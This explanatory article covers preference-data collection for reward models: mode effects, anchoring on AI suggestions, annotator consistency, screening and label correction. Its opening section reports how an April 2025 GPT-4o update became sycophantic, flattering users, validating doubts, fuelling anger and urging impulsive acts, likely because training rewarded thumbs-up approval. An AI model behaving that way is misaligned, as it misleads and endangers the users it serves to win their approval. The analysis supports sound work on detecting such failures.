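In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and learned how users' ratings can mislead. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

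The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of the user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably made the problem worse.

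A simple weighted average shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the candid answer's lead is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The candid answer still leads by 0.4 at a weight of 20% but trails by 0.2 at 40%, so training starts to favour flattery even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

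OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test comparing the model trained with and without that signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but also said it already used thumbs data to shape its models. OpenAI may therefore have changed how it used the clicks or how much weight it gave them.

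The account also doesn't explain why people clicked. A user may sincerely enjoy an answer that agrees with them and have nobody to impress. That isn't social desirability bias, so making the clicks anonymous wouldn't help.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The results were good, as one would expect if users liked the flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Developers who train on users' approval need at least one check that doesn't depend on it.

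Thumbs data are still useful for finding failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Before using it as a reward, a developer could, with the users' permission, ask outsiders to read a sample of the approved answers and mark those that agree with a false or harmful claim.

### Suggestions from a machine

Some annotation tools show a model's proposed label and ask a person to confirm or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 crowdworkers and collected over 7,000 annotations. The workers read short excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccines and the pandemic in New York, and picked the themes that applied. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of suggested themes, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with the suggestions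 already highlighted. Five people labelled each of the 200 New York excerpts in every condition.

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | Suggestions from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The groups given suggestions took longer than the unassisted group, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the unassisted group.

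The labels changed a great deal when annotators saw suggestions. Without them, annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest reason for a decision about vaccination. With a list of suggestions, they applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would draw a different conclusion about what mattered to New Yorkers.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the annotators' majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. The average score was 0.47 against unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen GPT-4's list. The score rose because the suggestions had changed the annotators' labels, not because the model had improved. The suggestions also made annotators agree with each other more, which developers often take as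 a sign of quality. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was better.

A suggestion such as "the AI prefers A" could influence choices between two answers in a similar way, although choosing themes is a different task. The likely cause is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. Anchored annotators may never form an independent view, whereas people with social desirability bias have a view but report another. The two biases also affect the data differently. Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B, and 40% of them adopt any suggestion they see. A then gets 70% of the choices when the machine suggests A, and 30% when it suggests B. Social desirability bias would favour the more respectable answer whichever one the machine suggested.

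These two effects can combine. Annotators may take a suggestion as a hint about what their employer wants, although telling them that it came from AI made little difference in Schroeder's experiment. The suggestion itself may also favour socially desirable answers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines social desirability bias in language models that label text, and describes models that are too lenient, overcorrect or default to neutral labels. Annotators who anchor on such a model could copy its bias even when nobody is watching them.

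People do reject machine suggestions when they can see the mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had prepared them by hand, with deliberate mistakes. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts. In a preference task, annotators would probably overrule a suggestion that favours an answer with a garbled sentence, but accept one that favours an answer with a subtle legal error.

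Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Participants who had expressed more sceptical views of AI a week earlier were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

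### What a designer can change

Anonymity is the most direct remedy for pressure from an audience. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) cites survey research that recommends it, along with neutral or third-person questions. Third-person questions are less suitable for preference data, because "Which answer would most people prefer?" asks annotators to guess about others. Complete anonymity is also a problem, because developers need to link each person's labels to find careless work. They can instead identify annotators by code numbers and keep the names with someone who never sees the labels. Even then, colleagues in a team of five may recognise the one person with unusual political views from their labels.

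Telling annotators to give their own opinions can support anonymity but can't replace it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard, and aimed to make the data untraceable to any individual. Annotators have less reason to believe such an instruction if a reviewer later marks their opinions as errors.

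For this reason, pay and future work should depend only on judgments that have a right answer. In a batch of 100 pairs, a developer could plant a clear factual error in 10 and use those to decide who stays. Reviewers could still read the other 90 to find confusing instructions, but disagreeing with a reviewer wouldn't affect anyone's pay or future work. This keeps some of the attention that supervision brings without rewarding people for guessing the supervisor's taste.

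Hiding the source of an answer prevents annotators from favoring it because of the source's reputation. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people rated a chatbot that gave feedback as less benevolent than a human who gave feedback. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators compared an AI answer with one from a user of a discussion site, in random order and without being told which was which. But the same page also asked which answer looked more human, and that question may have led them to guess the source while they chose the answer they liked. Developers who want a blind preference should ask for it first, on its own screen, and remove any sentence in which a model names itself.

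Annotators should make their own choice before they see a machine's. Haduong and Smith used this order in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. The form can lock the first choice, show the suggestion, and then let the annotator enter a revised choice. Storing both choices shows how often annotators changed their minds and in which direction, and the developer can train on the first. The extra step takes time, and some annotators may put little effort into the first choice if they know a suggestion will follow. Showing the suggestion on only a random fifth of the pairs, without telling annotators in advance which ones, would limit both problems.

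## Test a collection for mode effects and correct them

Researchers have rarely tested how deadlines, spoken answers or observers affect preference labels, so developers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether one of these affects their collection. The example here compares reading with listening, but the same steps work for any two modes.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer should first decide what the labels are for, because that determines which mode is the standard. For a voice assistant, the standard is listening, and a developer who hopes to save money by using readers needs to know how much their choices differ from listeners' choices. For a filter that removes false answers, the better mode is the one in which annotators catch more planted errors. Choosing one or two main outcomes in advance, such as how often annotators prefer the longer answer, keeps the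 developer from searching through dozens of measures until one differs between modes by chance.

The next step is to randomly assign annotators to a mode and give both groups the same pairs. Having everyone use both modes would take fewer people, but habits from one mode could carry over to the other. Both groups need the same attention check. Broukhim and colleagues used one that worked in both modes because it paired a sensible answer with a nonsensical one. Everything else should match too, including how quickly answers appear.

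Each group should also judge some pairs twice, to show how often people contradict themselves when the mode stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each person whose consistency the developer wants to estimate. At those rates, each person would need to judge roughly 190 to 400 items. Even 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 points around a consistency of 70%, which is too wide to rank individuals. A whole group's consistency is much easier to estimate. If 150 annotators each repeat two pairs in a later session, the margin is about 5 points.

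### How many judgments to collect

Suppose listeners choose the longer answer 50% of the time and readers 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

judgments, which comes to about 1,560. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them again and again. If each annotator makes m judgments, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, the requirements for each group are:

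| Judgments per annotator | Multiplier | Total judgments | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1,870 | 375 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,050 | 153 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,300 | 93 |

Twenty judgments per annotator is a reasonable compromise and requires about 3,000 judgments per group. At the speeds and pay in Broukhim's study, the whole comparison would cost around $2,200 in wages. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so the developer should estimate it in a pilot.

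The test also needs enough different prompts, because a mode may push annotators towards long answers on some prompts and short ones on others. Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 3,050 judgments per group, the test then has only about a 69% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points if the judgments cover 100 prompts, and a 42% chance if they cover 20. Adding annotators can't make up for having too few prompts.

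### How many ratings each answer needs

The formula for the ICC of an average, k × ICC/(1 + (k − 1) × ICC), is known as the Spearman–Brown formula, and it also shows how many ratings to collect. Broukhim's single-rating values of 0.24 for readers and 0.31 for listeners give these results:

| Ratings per answer | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
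| 30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The gains shrink quickly. Readers need about 13 ratings per answer to reach 0.80 and 29 to reach 0.90. Fewer are enough for training data, but a developer who wants to compare the modes pair by pair needs many. These figures apply to scores for single answers, and the winner within a pair is less stable.

More ratings reduce noise but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the layout leads raters to score the longer one 5 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 20 in the gap between the two scores. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time with one rater, 77% when nine raters' scores are averaged and 99% with a hundred. Comparing modes can expose such a bias only if the other mode doesn't share it.

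### Separating the mode from ordinary disagreement

Readers and listeners will disagree about many pairs just because people disagree. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) offers a way to account for this. Wong and colleagues developed the method with four million judgments of facial expressions from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They suggest also using it when instructions or forms change.

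The method starts with kappa, which allows for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The developer calculates it within each group, and then between the groups by pairing each reader's judgment with each listener's judgment of the same item. The last step is to divide:

adjusted agreement = κ between groups/√(κ within group 1 × κ within group 2)

If agreement is 0.24 among readers, 0.31 among listeners and 0.20 between the two groups, the adjusted figure is 0.73. With this much disagreement within each group, agreement between them could reach only about 0.27 even if the mode made no difference. Many researchers would overlook this limit and dismiss 0.20 because they expect at least 0.6 from good data.

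For preference data, the developer should apply this to choices or to the gap between two ratings, because high agreement on single ratings can hide disagreement about which answer is better. Choices should be coded by the answer the annotator preferred, not by its position on the screen. The developer should also compare average ratings separately, since a mode that raises every rating by 7 points hardly affects kappa. The adjusted figure is very uncertain when agreement within the groups is low. Recalculating it on many random resamples of the annotators and prompts gives a range.

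### Training on each mode and testing on both

A difference between modes may disappear in training or grow, so the developer should train one reward model on each group's labels and test both models on new judgments from each group. Three thousand judgments are few for this, so it makes sense to start from an existing reward model and fine-tune one copy on each set. Suppose the models predict the following shares of choices:

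| | Tested on readers | Tested on listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on readers | 68% | 61% |
| Trained on listeners | 64% | 65% |

In this invented example, each model scores 4 points higher than the other on the mode it was trained on, which suggests that the two groups taught the models different preferences. If the listener-trained model had scored 66% on readers and 59% on listeners, it would have done worse than the other model on both, and noisier training labels would be the likelier explanation. Chance also produces some differences, so the developer should train two more models on random halves of one group's labels and measure how much they differ.

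A collection can have a mode effect even if models don't do best on labels from their own mode. In Kern's experiment, layouts affected the trained classifiers even though no set of classifiers did best on labels from its own layout. It therefore helps to look at the scores directly, for example by checking how much each model's score rises when someone adds a sentence of padding.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. *Diverging Preferences* reports that ordinary reward models fail to distinguish pairs where annotators were unanimous from pairs where only a majority agreed, and tend to score one answer much higher in both cases. A model trained on 55% majorities may pick the same winners as one trained on 95% majorities, so the developer should compare how far apart each model scores the two answers, as well as which answer it scores higher.

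### When annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a response expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM answers that the same person rated more than once.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 |
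| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person was confused or not reading | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, though it may not be settled | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

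One proposal gives developers four checks: repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, and compare a person's judgments of different items that involve the same value. A judgment that changes when the item is repeated suggests a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order of the answers suggests a shortcut. Inconsistency across different items is harder to interpret. None of the checks detects someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

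In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. This doesn't show that most preference data are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency and used their own judgment about whether a stable preference was plausible. The ratings may also have depended on the competing answers, since a greeting could deserve a score as low as 10 when shown next to three warmer ones.

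In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would.

But the researchers measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings, not by asking the same question twice. Someone who rates every request about privacy at 80 counts as consistent, while someone who gives a harmless one 10 and a dangerous one 90 counts as inconsistent. The filter may therefore favour people who judge requests by topic over those who judge the details of each one. Some verdicts would also change if the developer kept a random half of the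 annotators. In a simulation with five annotators per request, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did.

Even when people really do contradict themselves, they may be answering honestly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants departed from their usual answer about 12–14% of the time on controversial cases and 1% or less on uncontroversial ones. Carelessness should have affected both kinds of case. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it in under 2% of trials, so misclicks explain little of the inconsistency. They seem to have been torn on the controversial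 cases, and a reward model should learn that the two options in such pairs are close.

Filtering might also remove some groups more than others. In PluriHarms, age, race, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, though this could differ in a collection where some people work in a second language. But the people the filter excluded were more permissive on average, so filtering still left their view underrepresented. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

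A more cautious approach is to exclude annotators only if they contradict themselves on pairs with an obvious winner, and to keep contradictions on close pairs as evidence that those pairs are close. The developer can also ask annotators about their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled the logical relation between paired sentences, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. Many apparent differences of opinion turned out to be errors, but some disagreement remained.

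### Screening out careless annotators

Developers often remove annotators whose labels differ from everyone else's. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters that do this. They used two datasets in which other researchers had already identified the spammers, who made up 15% of annotators in one and 19% in the other. The filters often removed honest dissenters. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators, and on one dataset removing nobody always worked at least as well. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. The few spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers.

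A fixed habit, such as favouring one side, is therefore a better warning sign than an unpopular opinion. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) randomised which option appeared on the left and excluded annotators who significantly favoured one side. Such a test needs a strict threshold. Someone with no side preference has about a 4% chance of choosing the same side at least 15 times out of 20, so excluding everyone who does so would wrongly remove about six of 153 honest annotators.

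Very fast answers are also suspicious, but the cutoff has to allow for the mode and the length of the responses being compared. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two short texts but is too little to hear two clips. With any screening rule, the developer can compare the modes with and without the excluded people to see whether the screening itself created a difference.

Recording how people read might be a better test of care. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that the 300 annotators had to uncover the words with the mouse. The annotators re-read part of the text in 54% of trials, most often the answer they later chose.

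| | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words uncovered | 58% | 57% |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |

People who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often. Skipping words made no detectable difference. These results give little support for excluding people who skim, and slow reading may only mean that the pair was hard to judge. But people who agree can still be wrong, and people skipped the ends of answers most, especially the ones they rejected. Planting errors in last sentences would test whether readers miss them and whether listeners, who can't skip ahead, catch more.

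Uncovering words with a mouse is itself a change of mode, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down. A developer could use it with a random subset of annotators and check whether their choices match those of the other annotators.

### Answers written by language models

Attention checks were designed to catch inattentive participants, and *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that language models can pass them. Estimates of how many participants use these models vary widely between platforms and methods.

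Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in a survey of 250 people in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete a whole survey. The share of participants who failed at least one of their five best tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The tests included analysing typing patterns and hiding instructions in transparent text that normally only a machine would read.

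The second study also gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. If genuine participants on Prolific fail at the same rate, nearly 40% of those flagged there are human. Without that baseline, a developer can't tell how many honest people a test excludes. Copying or pasting and writing style are weaker evidence than these tests. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something, but Xu and Malkin treat a single instance as inconclusive. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed machine-written answers, most cited the writing style, and the paper warns against penalising workers on such unreliable signs.

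Speed limits won't catch participants who use language models. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29% of the answers were then irrelevant or as short as "yes". Asking people not to use AI may help on a better platform. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked were flagged, compared with 4 of the 50 who weren't asked, although the numbers are small.

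Preference tasks are harder to protect because a click leaves no typing to analyse, though annotators could be required to type a reason for a few pairs. Machine answers can also look like a mode effect if one mode is easier to automate. Suppose people choose the longer answer half the time and a language model chooses it 80% of the time. If 8% of readers use the model and no listeners do, readers will choose the longer answer 2.4 percentage points more often than listeners. If 41% of readers use it, the difference will be about 12 points.

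### Correcting the labels

If the modes differ and the developer can't collect everything again, they can correct the existing data in several ways. Each correction depends on an assumption that the developer can at least partly check with the experiment.

A developer can rescale a tie threshold chosen for one mode to suit the other. In Broukhim's study, the average gap behind a declared preference was 41.7 points for readers and 27.9 for listeners, so a 30-point threshold for readers would correspond to about 20 points for listeners. This assumes that listening shrinks every gap by the same proportion.

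**Mode in the reward model.** The developer can tell the reward model which mode produced each label. Adding a fixed number of points for audio achieves nothing, because both answers in a pair receive it and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap. The mode has to change how much a feature counts, as in

score gap = quality gap + cₘ × length difference

where cₘ is the weight on length in mode m. Suppose each extra 100 words is worth 0.4 to readers and 0.1 to listeners, and answer A is 200 words longer than B but 0.5 lower in quality. Readers then choose A 57% of the time and listeners 43%. When training a voice assistant, the developer sets the mode to audio. The method assumes that similar people judged similar prompts in both modes. It also leaves in place any length bias that the two modes share.

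Counterbalancing the order, so that each answer appears first half the time, turns a recency effect into noise, but that noise still weakens the recorded preference. If 20% of annotators always choose the second answer and 75% of the others prefer A, the recorded share for A is 70%, and the learned reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Adding position to the reward model as a separate term can recover some of the loss if position affects most people in a similar way.

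**Weighting.** Survey researchers give some people's answers more weight so that the sample matches the population. Suppose 80% of annotators but only half of users are under 40, and 70% of younger annotators prefer A compared with 40% of older ones. Weighting lowers A's share from 64% to 55%. It also makes the estimate less precise, so 1,000 equally informative judgments give only as much precision as about 640 unweighted ones. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that weighting works only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both who takes part and how they judge, and that some crowdworkers give false details to protect their privacy. Weighting can correct for an unrepresentative mix of annotators, but not for a layout that makes everyone favour tidy answers.

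A developer can collect a **bridge sample**, in which some annotators judge the same pairs in both modes, a few days apart, with a random half starting in each mode. The developer then uses their answers to convert the remaining labels from one mode to the other. The conversion is valid only if the bridge pairs resemble the rest and the first judgment doesn't influence the second. Noise can also bias the conversion. If the readers' average ratings have a reliability of 0.74, a simple regression of listeners' ratings on them will give a slope about 26% too small, which shrinks every converted gap by the same proportion. Dividing the slope by 0.74 corrects this.

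A bridge sample can't always correct a mode effect. In Broukhim's experiment, subtracting the average effect of the medium would have corrected almost nothing, because the effects on different prompts nearly cancelled out. Converting the labels separately for short and long answers, or for first messages and follow-ups, might work better. If the effect still varies a lot within those groups, the developer needs new labels collected in the right mode.

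### What the documentation should state

Later users can't check for mode effects unless they know how the developer collected the labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend publishing the instructions, examples, test questions and wording, along with information about the annotators. American polling firms that join a transparency scheme make similar disclosures, and their polls have been more accurate than other firms', though careful firms may be more willing to join. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls for releasing each person's labels instead of only the majority label, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) asks for confidence intervals around agreement figures. Detailed records of behaviour can threaten annotators' privacy, so the developer should get their consent and may need to publish only summaries of timing or mouse data.

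The documentation for a preference dataset should state:

- the intended use, and the mode in which users will receive the outputs
- how annotators received the outputs and gave their answers, including the voice and speed of any audio
- the exact questions, answer options and instructions, with a screenshot of every version of the form
- time limits, minimum times, rates of pay and what bonuses depended on
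- who could see the labels, and whether annotators saw a machine's suggestion before choosing
- how the developer recruited and trained annotators, what languages they worked in and what devices they used
- how the developer assigned people to modes and ordered the pairs and answers
- the number of judgments per pair and per person, with each label under an anonymous code, including ties, "can't say" answers and repeats
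- every rule for excluding people, how many it removed in each mode, and the results with and without them
- agreement within and between modes, with confidence intervals, the amount of missing data and how common each answer was
- any weights or other corrections, with the original labels alongside
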